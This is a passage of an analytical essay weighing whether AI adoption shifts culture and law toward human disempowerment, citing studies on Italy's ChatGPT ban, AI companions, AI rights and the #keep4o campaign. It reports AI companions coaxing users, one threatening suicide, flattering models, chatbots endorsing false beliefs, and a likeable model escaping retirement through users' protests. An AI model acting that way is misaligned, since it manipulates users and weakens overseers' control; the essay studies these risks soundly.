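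In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same event. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban to four weeks after it. Productivity in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban. It fell by about 15% among the quarter of developers newest to GitHub, whose productivity had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back.

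A longer window suits software, which takes weeks to write, but it does not explain the whole disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues got similar overall results from the first week alone. They present the first-week estimate as a check on evasion, assuming that few people had set up a VPN by then, but the search data suggest that Italians' searches for VPNs peaked that week.

None of this measures adoption directly, since a developer can write the same amount of code with or without ChatGPT. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) come closer in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, which applied AI-text detectors to financial analysts' work and found that Italian analysts used less AI during the ban. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

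The ban may have affected analysts more than open-source programmers because, as Bertomeu and colleagues note in their earlier paper, many companies restrict VPNs on their networks, whereas many open-source programmers work for themselves. If so, the link from regulation to adoption is strongest in organisations that have something to lose by breaking a rule. Those are also the organisations that matter most for loss of human control. A bank would find it much harder to conceal an AI system that approves its loans than a programmer would to conceal using a chatbot at home.

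Scientists, like the programmers, used ChatGPT despite restrictions. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained software to detect ChatGPT's writing style in the abstracts of preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. By August 2023 about 12.6% of preprints showed signs of ChatGPT, and use was higher in countries where people had no legal access to it, most of all in China. Scientists there had more to gain from help with English, so the restrictions may still have reduced use, but they clearly did not come close to stopping it.

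A ban is also a poor guide to what happens when a government relaxes milder rules. In the United States, few state laws bound AI companies by the end of 2025, so there was little to relax, and adoption grew quickly anyway. Loose regulation may have allowed that growth, but a change in regulation cannot have started it.

### What a count of state laws can show

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, argues that rules do not slow adoption. ARI's *State-Level AI Laws May Drive Adoption of AI Tools* compares the number of AI laws in each American state with how often its residents search Google for three chatbots. The correlations are 0.42 for ChatGPT, 0.46 for Gemini and 0.45 for Claude, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

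A common cause could produce figures like these by itself. Suppose the size of a state's technology industry correlates at 0.65 with both its number of AI laws and its searches for chatbots. If nothing else connects laws and searches, they will still correlate at 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.42. ARI itself mentions active technology sectors and better digital infrastructure as possible explanations. Denford and colleagues found that legislatures were more active on AI in some young or high-income states, where people would probably have tried chatbots early regardless of the law. Chatbot use could also lead to regulation, since legislators have more reason to regulate a product that many of their voters use.

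The two measures also have faults. The count of laws does not reflect how strict they are, and people search for ChatGPT out of worry as well as to use it. Business use does not show the same pattern. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America*, a 2025 analysis of the Census Bureau's survey of firms, found that differences in AI use between states were small and "not meaningful".

The correlation also does not support ARI's more modest claim that state laws do not harm adoption. A law could cut chatbot use in California by a tenth and still leave Californians searching for chatbots more than most Americans. Companies also tend to sell one version of a chatbot nationwide, so a Californian law may change what Texans use, and a comparison between states would not show that effect.

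*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) used detection software on the websites, emails and X posts of candidates for American office between 2023 and 2025. By 2025, about half the states had laws that prohibited deceptive AI content in elections or required campaigns to label it. In a model that adjusted for party, incumbency, funding and type of race, candidates in states that prohibited such content produced about 15% more AI material than candidates in states without a law.

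Gueorguieva and colleagues then compared candidates in the same state before and after its law took effect, relative to candidates elsewhere in the same year. The overall difference disappeared. Candidates for federal office produced slightly less AI material when a law was in effect, while those for state and municipal office showed no clear change. The researchers warn that even this comparison does not establish cause. The laws are also a weak test of regulation, because they cover only deceptive material and nobody had yet litigated under them. None of the 505 X posts with images that the software had flagged as AI-made carried a label.

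### Rules that make buyers more willing

There is a sound argument behind ARI's claim, even if the correlation does not establish it. A buyer who cannot tell a safe product from a dangerous one may buy neither. Let q be the chance that an AI system works properly, V its value if it does and L the loss if it does not. A hospital will buy the system only if

qV − (1 − q)L > price.

In an invented example, V is 100, L is 200 and the price is 20. If the hospital thinks q is 0.7, the left side is only 10 and it does not buy. If compulsory testing raises q to 0.9 and the price to 35, the left side rises to 70, so the stricter rule leads the hospital to buy. For a hospital that already trusted the supplier, the same rule would only have raised the price.

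People say that rules would reassure them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a Portuguese survey in which transparency and strong regulation were the most important elements of trust in AI used by public bodies. But people who say they would trust a regulated system may not use it.

A randomised experiment on managers suggests the opposite. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) showed more than a thousand American managers different proposals for AI rules. Larsen reports that managers who read about regulation attached more importance to safety and privacy but became less inclined to adopt AI. The experiment predates ChatGPT and measured intentions rather than purchases. It also covered only managers, who think about the cost of compliance, while any reassurance from regulation goes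 mostly to their customers.

The end of the Italian ban is a rough test of the trust argument, because ChatGPT returned with better privacy protection. If distrust had been holding developers back, they should have become more productive than before the ban, but in Bonabi and colleagues' data their productivity only returned to its earlier level. Developers did review and discuss other people's code 9.6% more than before the ban. But this activity had not clearly fallen during the ban, so neither restored access nor better privacy obviously explains the rise. Developers were in any case among the people least likely to have avoided ChatGPT over privacy.

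A better test may come when the EU's duties for high-risk systems take effect. Researchers could compare sales of software that screens job applicants, which the rules cover, with sales of office software that falls just outside the rules. If trust matters more than cost, sales of the regulated software should rise relative to sales of the unregulated software.

If strict rules reassure buyers, public wariness could increase AI adoption, because a wary public would demand such rules. The loop would then have two negative links, so its gain would be positive.

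### Use has risen and approval has not

The other link, from adoption to attitudes, holds only if people become more favourable to AI as they use it. The American pollster Pew Research Center has asked US adults whether they have ever used ChatGPT and, in separate surveys, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited.

| Year | Had used ChatGPT | More concerned than excited about AI |
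|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Not yet released | 37% |
| 2022 | Not asked | 38% |
| 2023 | 18% | 52% |
| 2024 | 23% | 51% |
| 2025 | 34% | 50% |

News coverage is a likelier cause of the rise in concern about AI than use of it, since coverage also reached people who had never opened a chatbot. Use did rise while approval fell, as one would expect if the loop damps itself, but nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, when fewer than one adult in five had tried ChatGPT. For use alone to explain the 14-point rise, nearly four in five of those users would have had to change from unconcerned to concerned. In the two years after August 2023, the share of adults who had used ChatGPT almost doubled, and concern barely moved.

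On this evidence, the link from using AI to attitudes toward it is close to zero rather than clearly negative. Later polls, including the November 2026 exit poll, show no sign that Americans have become more positive about AI.

Companies adopted AI rapidly while public concern was high. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), which developed its own measure of adoption, found that the share of large listed American companies that had adopted AI more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022. Technology companies moved fastest, while adoption among the others was slow but accelerating. This growth fits the earlier point that many firms do not have to wait for public acceptance.

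National averages could still hide a change among users. People who use AI more tend to view it more favourably on some questions. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), heavier users among the public were more supportive of building AI that has experiences of its own and less supportive of banning it. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found that chatbot use was one of the main factors associated with how concerned Americans were. Neither result shows that use changed attitudes, because people who already like a technology tend to try it sooner.

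The same problem can make users' attitudes appear to worsen. Suppose 20% of a population uses AI and 70% of those users like it. Another 40% of the population then starts using it because their employers require it, and only 40% of these new users like it. Approval among users falls from 70% to 50% even though nobody has changed their mind.

Surveying the same people over time avoids this problem but creates others. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed employees of an American state transport department before they received Microsoft's Copilot assistant and again in the eighth week. Employees could only report their expectations in the first survey, while in the second they reported their experience, so a lower score might reflect disappointment with Copilot rather than a less positive view of AI. Eight weeks is also a short time for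 values to change.

Even if experience makes people like AI more, they may not want looser rules. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024), participants saw how well AI could imitate public figures in a debate. Those who changed their opinions became more favorable toward AI in debates but also saw more need for regulation. Their responses don't fit Sahoo's chain, which requires acceptance of AI to reduce the demand for rules.

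### Dependence without approval

A defender of the culture-first argument can answer that approval is the wrong thing to measure, because culture includes practices, and a habit that people resent can still be a cultural change. A translator may dislike AI but use it every day because her clients now set their rates on the assumption that she does. If enough people are in her position, society could come to depend on AI while most of its members wish it had never been invented.

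Italy shows how quickly this kind of dependence can affect politics. ChatGPT had been available for only four months when the ban began. Bertomeu and colleagues record that within days Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, was calling for its return, arguing that young people, companies and start-ups were using it and that Italy would fall behind other European countries. His argument did not depend on Italians approving of AI. The regulator restored access because OpenAI had made changes, so his complaint may have had no effect, but it illustrates how adoption could affect regulation without first changing public attitudes.

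Research on social media can measure dependence separately from approval. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students kept it. The average was about $59. But the students were willing to pay $28 on average to have everyone at their university, including themselves, give it up. Many of them used TikTok mainly because others did, and would have preferred a world without it.

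Researchers could ask people who use AI at work how much they would need to be paid to give it up alone, and how much they would pay for their whole profession to give it up. Workers who want compensation in the first case but would pay in the second depend on AI without approving of it. If workers would instead give up AI as their opinion of it fell, worsening attitudes would reduce adoption and damp the feedback loop between the two. Repeating the questions each year would show which pattern was becoming more common.

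Chatbots sometimes go offline for hours without warning, and these outages provide another test. If the work offices lose in an hour without AI grows each year while approval stays flat or falls, dependence is growing independently of approval. The comparison would have to adjust for the number of users, since more users would raise the total loss even if each depended on AI no more than before.

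Surveys would also have to ask about use, dependence and approval separately. Some already do part of this. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) interviewed Chinese painters every year about how often they use AI, whether they think it will shrink the market for their work and how they feel about it overall, so a painter could report both heavy use and deep worry. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) asked one group to discuss social and emotional matters with a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day and another to use AI as usual, and tracked attachment and dependence for five weeks. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) gave participants different AI tools and asked them before and after using them whether AI should be regulated.

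A multi-year study that combined these features could follow workers whose employers introduced AI at different times for reasons unrelated to the staff. The most worrying result for human control would be that workers liked AI no better but stopped asking for rules because they had become too dependent on it to risk losing it.

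## AI companions and AI rights as a test case

AI companions are the most favourable case for the culture-first argument because people who confide in one often grow fond of it, whereas a worker can depend on AI and still dislike it. In this version of the argument, some people who become attached to an AI system conclude that it has feelings. They ask for laws that protect it from deletion or let it own property, and legislators who want their votes agree. Each step makes people and laws more accommodating to AI. Sahoo's chain requires this shift, but polls on AI rules do not show it.

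A legal right would also be hard to withdraw. Voters who believe that an AI system can suffer would see the loss of its protection as cruelty, whereas people who lose a tax break complain about money. An AI system that could own property and go to court could also pay to defend its own rights. Public sympathy that lasted only a few years could therefore have permanent effects, even if the loop gain were far below one.

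### How attached people become

Common Sense Media, an organisation that rates media for families, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in the spring of 2025. It found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. About a third of users found talking to companions at least as satisfying as talking to friends, but 80% of users still spent more time with friends than with companions.

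Companionship is a small part of what people do with general-purpose chatbots. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified 1.9% of messages as about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% as games and role-play. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be about 1.2 million people.

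The number may grow, because attachment takes time. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reviews two small studies of people who used Replika, a companion app. In interviews, 18 users described the chatbot as accepting and non-judgmental. A later study followed 25 users for twelve weeks and found that relationships mostly formed gradually, though users varied widely in how much they told the chatbot about themselves.

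If companions replaced friends, the result would be participation displacement. Sahoo proposes to track it with an index,

H / (H + A),

where H is the time people spend socialising with each other and A the time they spend socialising with AI. This measure has a flaw. Suppose a student who talks to friends for two hours a day starts talking to a chatbot for half an hour as well. Her index falls from 1 to 0.8, although her friends have lost nothing. To show displacement, researchers would have to find that H itself falls.

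The evidence on whether using chatbots makes people lonelier is ambiguous. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who spent more time on it each day tended to be lonelier and to socialise less with other people. But the researchers randomly assigned only the type of chatbot and conversation, and participants decided how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked for longer.

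### Whether attachment becomes a moral view

Many people already think chatbots might have experiences. In *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024), Colombatto and Fleming asked 300 Americans about ChatGPT, and 67% saw at least some possibility that it was conscious. People who used it more often attributed more consciousness to it. This is consistent with use leading people to see chatbots as conscious, but people who readily see a mind in a machine may also use chatbots more because they enjoy talking to them more.

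The Sentience Institute, which studies how people's moral concern expands, has asked Americans about the consequences of such beliefs. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 2021 and 2023. In 2023, one in five adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, meaning that they could have feelings, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. Moral concern for AI had risen since 2021.

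Support for a ban on developing sentient AI was much higher, at 69%. The two positions are compatible, because someone who thinks a sentient machine would deserve rights has a good reason to oppose building one. Moral concern can therefore lead people to call for less AI, which would slow adoption.

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, the median member of the public gave a 30% chance that AI systems with experiences of their own would exist by 2034. More people supported than opposed protecting the welfare of such systems, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. This comparison suggests that even a widespread belief in AI consciousness might change the law only a little. Most people think that pigs can feel pain, yet the law still treats them as property. Legislators gave companies the power to own property and sue because it was useful, although nobody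 thinks that a company feels anything.

Legislators respond to what voters believe, so a campaign for AI rights could succeed or fail regardless of whether AI systems deserve moral consideration. Whether they deserve it still matters for judging the result. Some legal protection might be right if AI systems can suffer, even if it reduced human control, but otherwise people would be giving up control for nothing.

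### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI unintentionally tested how attached users react to losing an AI system. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. The company later acknowledged that some users preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and needed more time to move their work to another model.

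*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compares Japanese and English reactions, some of which were strongly felt. One Japanese user had cried all morning over losing a bond with a friend, and an English-speaking user compared the removal to losing a companion. But other commenters complained only that the new model reasoned badly or contradicted itself.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 of the campaign's posts. Only 402 (27%) showed signs of attachment, such as treating the model as a companion, and only 93 of those also expressed dependence on it as a working tool. Many users said that GPT-5 was less creative or had an unpleasant manner, and paying customers in particular objected that OpenAI had taken away their right to choose their tools. One user wanted "to be able to pick who I talk to", which is a demand for the user's freedom to choose, even though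 "who" suggests a person.

Wu reached a similar conclusion from a much larger collection of 61,846 posts on X between August 2025 and March 2026. Users wanted to keep GPT-4o because of what they had built up with it, but also because they thought its replacement was inadequate or OpenAI's decisions were unreasonable. Their demands concerned how a company should manage and retire its models. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family as GPT-4o. The collection covers only posts with the hashtag, so it shows what campaigners thought but not how many ChatGPT users agreed.

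*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) is less sympathetic, interpreting the campaign as grief over a broken attachment rather than a reasoned judgement that the new models were worse. Its title contradicts the users' claim that the newer models had lost their empathy. The paper also cites a researcher's warning that training a model to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This would be a serious problem for human control, because a likeable model could avoid shutdown through its users' opposition, without any plan of its own.

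In this case OpenAI kept control over which model people used. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that it could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. On 13 February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT after about two weeks' notice. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, though this figure understates its popularity because people on the free plan could not choose it. The protests had delayed the retirement by 190 days.

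The public campaign addressed a company and mostly concerned users' rights, so it did not reach the stage of asking legislators to protect an AI system for its own sake. A few people do ask for this. The United Foundation of AI Rights, which the Texan businessman Michael Samadi founded after conversations with a chatbot persona called Maya, had three human members when the Guardian wrote about it in August 2025.

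Companies have gone further than legislatures. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases for as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the loss to users who value a particular model and the possibility that models have welfare. This modest protection against deletion supports the early steps of the chain, but it is voluntary and Anthropic could withdraw it.

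### What legislatures did

Laws on companions and on AI personhood have mostly moved the other way.

| Measure | Trigger | Date | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota and Utah personhood laws | Mainly campaigns for the rights of animals and nature | 2022, 2023 and 2024 | The state may not treat AI as a legal person |
| New York's first companion law | Fears of self-harm and emotional dependence | In force 5 November 2025 | A procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and a notice at least every three hours that the companion is not human |
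| California's SB 243 | Sewell Setzer's death, and later Adam Raine's | Signed 13 October 2025, in force 1 January 2026 | A suicide procedure, reminders to minors every three hours, and a right for injured users to sue |
| Ohio's House Bill 469 (proposed) | Worry that people would give AI the powers of a spouse or an owner | Introduced September 2025 | AI could not marry, own property or run a company |
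| China's rules on human-like AI services | Officials' concern about addiction and dependence | Draft December 2025, in force 15 July 2026 | In the draft, a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a guardian's consent before minors use emotional companions |

California's law also requires operators to report annually, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. New York lets its attorney general seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The state added a law on unsafe chatbot behaviour with children in October 2026.

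China's draft came closest to directly addressing Sahoo's concern. It prohibited providers from making it a design goal to replace social interaction, and required them to intervene when users showed signs of dependence. Sahoo recommends similar rules for companion platforms, including disclosure that the companion is artificial, limits on designs that exploit loneliness, and referral to a human when a user becomes dependent. He thinks legislators must act early, while the public still wants protection. At least some had done so by the time he published his paper, since California and New York already had companion laws.

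The personhood laws are weaker evidence of a reaction against companions. Idaho's law came before ChatGPT, so a backlash against chatbots cannot explain it. Its text lists AI alongside animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects, and Utah's law rules out personhood for bodies of water, plants and weather. Legislators seem to have worried mainly about lawsuits on behalf of rivers and animals and to have included AI as a precaution. Ohio's bill is different because it focuses on AI and came after companions became popular. It would also declare AI systems non-sentient.

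These measures mostly restrict companions or deny AI rights, the opposite of what the culture-first argument predicts. Attachment seems to have affected legislators mainly through the people it harmed. Legislators can build a hearing around a teenager's death and the grieving family's story, but they have no reason to hold one about adults who are content talking to a chatbot every evening. The link from companion use to regulation has therefore been negative so far, which damps the loop.

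The restrictions are mild, however. A reminder every three hours does not stop an adult from spending the evening with a companion, and a law that sets conditions for a product still allows companies to sell it. A defender of the culture-first argument could see these laws as setting the terms on which society is coming to accept companions as part of ordinary life.

It is also early, since a 13-year-old in the 2025 survey cannot vote until 2030. The laws that deny AI personhood would not bind that generation, because any later legislature could repeal them by an ordinary vote. If a right is harder to take away than a prohibition is to repeal, supporters of AI rights could lose several times and still get a lasting result from one win.

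AI rights could still succeed if most voters oppose them, because a small group that cares intensely can have more influence than a large group that hardly cares. Suppose that 2% of voters want to protect their AI companions, and half of them, or 1% of the electorate, would change their vote over the issue. If 60% of voters oppose AI rights but only one in a hundred of them would change their vote, that is 0.6% of the electorate, so a candidate gains by siding with the minority. These numbers are invented, and nobody has yet shown that companion users vote as a bloc.

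TikTok is a precedent for a political campaign by users attached to a product. In March 2024 the app urged its American users to call Congress to oppose a bill that would force its Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban. Many called, but a House committee approved the bill 50–0 the same day. When the ban took effect in January 2025, however, President Trump declined to enforce it and repeatedly postponed it over the next year until a sale went through. He had credited the app with helping him win young voters, though investors and relations with China also gave him reasons to delay. Users' attachment may have helped weaken enforcement of the law despite doing little to stop its passage, an effect that a list of statutes would not show.

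### Influence without rights

Kulveit and colleagues announced their paper on the forum LessWrong, where a critic argued that people were unlikely to lose control completely. One of his reasons was that no powerful society would grant AI systems strong rights, particularly property rights, before it was fairly confident that they shared human values. Even if companies ran almost entirely on AI, he expected people to keep owning the profits.

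The critic did not think relationships with AI could overturn this, because the intuitive case against strong AI rights seems very persuasive today. He also noted that people can accept a relationship with an AI system without letting it become rich and powerful. But if AI progressed slowly, such relationships might be the part of culture that worried him most, since attitudes would have time to change.

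One of the paper's co-authors replied that he agreed about rights in law but not about power in practice. He expected competition to push people to hand decisions to AI systems, and he expected oversight to be difficult. The critic's three assumptions concerned rights, honest AI systems and the absence of a major war. The co-author considered the one about rights the most important and expected it to start failing first. He also thought that people could lose most of their influence without any of the three failing completely.

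The critic and the co-author could both be right, because the critic was mainly defending a prediction about law and the co-author was mainly predicting who would make decisions. For example, Ohio could forbid AI from owning property while every large company in the state let AI choose its investments. The co-author's reason for expecting the assumption to fail also supports the economy-first argument, since competition could give AI systems power in practice even if people never grew fond of them or believed they deserved it.

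Companies also have a financial reason to oppose formal rights. Another commenter observed that AI systems with strong rights would cost more to use, since their owners might have to pay them or let them refuse work. A company that sells companions gains from users who are too attached to leave, but it would lose control of its product if the companion could own itself. It would probably lobby for easy access to companions and against their legal independence. Companies have lobbied extensively on AI law, so their opposition is an obstacle missing from the chain from attachment to rights.

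Strong rights may not be necessary, though. Another commenter suggested that an AI system could work through a person who lends it a bank account and a legal identity, or could manage assets that a person owns only on paper. For example, a widower might ask his AI companion how to invest his savings, whom to trust in the family and how to vote, and follow its advice every time. No law on AI personhood would apply, because he makes each decision himself. He could also stop at any time, whereas a legal right would remain in force even after a change of mind. His arrangement is therefore less dangerous than a legal right, but only if he remains willing and able to disagree with the companion.

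This kind of influence need not mean that humans as a whole lose control. In the discussion of *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, a co-author compared people's future to that of monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some humans represent the monkeys loyally, but others create wealth more freely. Eventually taxes and rising rents force even monkeys with investments to sell their land, and they go broke. The co-author meant to show that loyal AI representatives might not be enough to protect people.

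The comparison works only because the other humans can own the forest. AI systems without property rights could not buy it, so the buyers would be companies or governments. If humans still controlled those organisations, power would be concentrated among a few people. For all humans to lose control, the owners would also have to approve whatever their AI systems recommended, as the widower does.

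Researchers could look for this pattern long before anyone grants AI a right. They could ask users to record the advice their companions give about money, family and politics, and how often they reject it. They could also arrange for some of the advice to be poor. If users still reject less advice the longer they use a companion, companions are gaining influence that no personhood law would prevent.

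## Whether people would notice a harmful cultural change

Sahoo treats culture as more dangerous than the economy or the state mainly because people may not notice when it gets worse. A widower who always follows his AI companion's advice may never feel that he has lost anything, and Sahoo thinks a whole society could end up in the same position. He argues that people can tell when they cannot find work or when their votes stop mattering. But they learn from their culture what to want, what to find beautiful and what to resist. If AI made the culture worse, it would also change the standards by which people judge it, and they would experience the damage as a change in what they want. Sahoo calls this the reflexivity problem and describes cultural disempowerment as "self-concealing".

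He overstates the contrast with the economy and the state. Job applicants rejected by software may never learn why, and few voters can trace a law to a lobbyist. People also notice some cultural losses. Sahoo's remedy for Indigenous communities builds on existing frameworks for Indigenous data sovereignty, which give communities control over data about themselves. Communities probably demanded that control because they had noticed something wrong.

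### A weak claim and a strong one

Sahoo makes a weak and a strong version of the claim that people would not notice a harmful cultural change. The weak version is that some harmful changes go unnoticed by most of the people they affect, as when he writes that cultural drift "may never trigger the subjective experience of loss". The strong version is that no one affected can notice. He implies this when he writes that people can in principle recognise economic and political disempowerment but not cultural disempowerment. His definition of memetic capture also fits the strong version, because it requires that people can no longer recognise the displacement.

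If the strong version were true, and nobody inside a damaged culture could recognise the harm, nobody could have good evidence for that version. Sahoo lives in the culture that he believes algorithms began to damage years ago, so his own alarm would not be evidence of harm. A survey would not help either, because its respondents and the researchers who interpret it belong to the same culture.

Probability theory gives the same result. An observation multiplies the odds that a community has been captured by

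p(observation | capture) / p(observation | harmless change).

Suppose a survey finds that people are content with their AI friends. If capture is perfectly hidden from the people it affects, they are certain to be content. They are also likely to be content after a harmless change, and if that likelihood is, say, 95%, the survey multiplies the odds of capture relative to harmless change by only about 1.05. Widespread unhappiness would show that the strong version is false for that community, but no survey result could give it more than slight support.

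A defender can instead argue for the weak version, that older people, outsiders or communities that adopt AI later would still see what had changed. This version is testable and fits better with American polls, in which concern about AI has stayed high while use has grown.

### What people notice and what they miss

Several experiments support the weak version. Most participants in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* did not realise the assistant had influenced them. *Reactive Writers* suggests a reason. Writers who adapted the assistant's suggestions worked its framing into their own tone and experiences, so the result may have felt like their own view.

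People can also be wrong about which systems influence them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants worked with an accurate algorithm, a biased one and one that made random errors. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the biased algorithm had increased their bias as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy. Flattery may be equally hard to detect. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes experiments in which people often called flattering models "objective" or "fair" even when the models only repeated the users' opinions.

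Warnings did not help people who used biased writing assistants, but they did help in the three experiments of *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants classified items with the help of a biased AI system. In two of the experiments, those who had been told about its errors followed its bad advice less often. In the third, the warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions while the AI was helping, but it made them less likely to repeat the bias when they later decided alone. People who have been warned can check advice on a classification task because it has right answers, but they can't check an opinion on the death penalty in the same way. The result from the writing assistants is therefore the better guide to whether warnings help when values are at stake.

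In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for unnoticed influence outside the laboratory. They used software to search 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for any that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received better ratings than average.

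Whether users noticed a problem depended on what had gone wrong. In one group of about 50 cases, users adopted conspiracy theories and other false beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Many seem to have acted on these beliefs, for example by ending relationships, and most still held them. In another group of about 50, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted. They often regretted it at once, and some said "It wasn't me". The difference may be that users soon learn from an angry reply that a message was bad, whereas believers can usually fit new events into a conspiracy theory.

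Values matter most to Sahoo's argument. Sharma and colleagues found no evidence in the main sample that Claude had actually distorted anyone's value judgements, but they point out that their method would have missed users who felt no regret, or who felt it and did not tell the chatbot. Their results show that people can hold false beliefs without recognising them, but leave open whether people's values can change without their noticing.

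### A town that prefers AI friends

Over twenty years, most people in a town might come to prefer AI friends to human ones and report that they are content. Sahoo could call this capture, while a critic could call it an ordinary change of taste, like the move from letters to telephone calls. Researchers could not tell the two apart by surveying people's contentment, so they would need other evidence.

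They could ask what the residents valued before. If the residents had once said that such a town would be a lonely place, that answer would deserve some weight, because AI friends had not yet influenced it. But this test also counts against good changes, because it shows only that people changed their minds, not whether they were right to. Many Americans who opposed same-sex marriage in 1990 later accepted it, and their earlier opposition does not show that they were harmed.

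Sharma and colleagues use a more flexible standard, under which a value judgement is inauthentic if it conflicts with the person's own deeper principles. In their example, someone who cares about a forest talks to an AI assistant and, without noticing the pressure, comes to think that economic needs should override its protection. A resident of the town who still believes neighbours should look after each other, but has not visited one for years, may be in a similar position. If AI has changed her principles as well, there may be no conflict left for this standard to identify.

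Another approach is to ask whether residents would keep their preference after informed reflection. They would need to know how the company designed its AI friends and what people get from human friendship, and those who had never had a close human friend might have to experience it first. Unlike a comparison with the past, this test allows for people changing their values for good reasons. However, people reflect using the values they already have, and residents might discuss the question with the AI friends they were assessing.

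Some of the relevant facts do not depend on anyone's values. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that it acted warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

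People kept wanting the warm versions even as they found them less appealing. Those who talked to the warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than those who talked to the cold versions, and their intention to seek AI companionship in future was about 6 points higher. Their emotional and social health was no better. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may have been ordinary reluctance to say goodbye.

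This trial supports part of the reflexivity argument, because using the product made people want more of it, which changed the preferences they would judge it by. But it also counts against the strong version, because participants reported that the AI had become less engaging, so they had noticed at least some of the change. In the imagined town, researchers could ask separately how much residents enjoy their AI friends, how much they would miss them and whether their health has improved. If enjoyment and health fell while attachment grew, capture would be a more plausible explanation than a change of taste.

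It is also unclear whether residents could undo a harmful cultural change. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. Even so, some participants had already left their companions. The sample is small, and the researchers approached some participants because they had posted about their experiences online.

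People find it hard to leave a spouse or give up a language, so difficulty in leaving an AI friend does not prove capture. But a company profits from this difficulty and can design for it. If a whole town had AI friends, a resident who gave hers up might also find that the clubs had closed and nobody else was looking for company. If volunteers gave up their AI friends together for a month, researchers would see how easily human friendships recovered, but they would learn little about people who could leave and never wanted to.

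A town that knew how its AI friends worked, still enjoyed them and could return to human friends without much trouble would have a good case for being left alone. Sahoo accepts that a community may legitimately choose a culture in which AI plays a large part, provided it keeps the means to change course. Even then, residents could be happy with AI friends that in effect decided how the town voted, so their contentment would not show that they were still in control.

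### Seeing a harm and stopping it

The LessWrong critic who doubted that AI would get strong rights also doubted that AI culture could fool everyone. He worried about manipulative content, but guessed that people would recognise anything obviously bad before it was too late. In his example, the media have persuaded a tenth of the population to prefer gold statues of AI gods to having enough to eat. The rest can see what has happened, and he asked what would stop a politician from winning their votes by promising to end it.

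The co-author who replied thought that even obvious harm might go uncorrected. He wrote that politicians already keep some policies that have terrible results because they would lose support by changing them. A chief executive who notices that her company is causing harm can shut down the department responsible, but not the equivalent department at every competitor. Another commenter pointed to climate change, where scientists broadly agree but governments still do too little. The critic thought climate science was less alarming than the commenter implied, and he wondered how the world could be so prosperous if coordination were so difficult.

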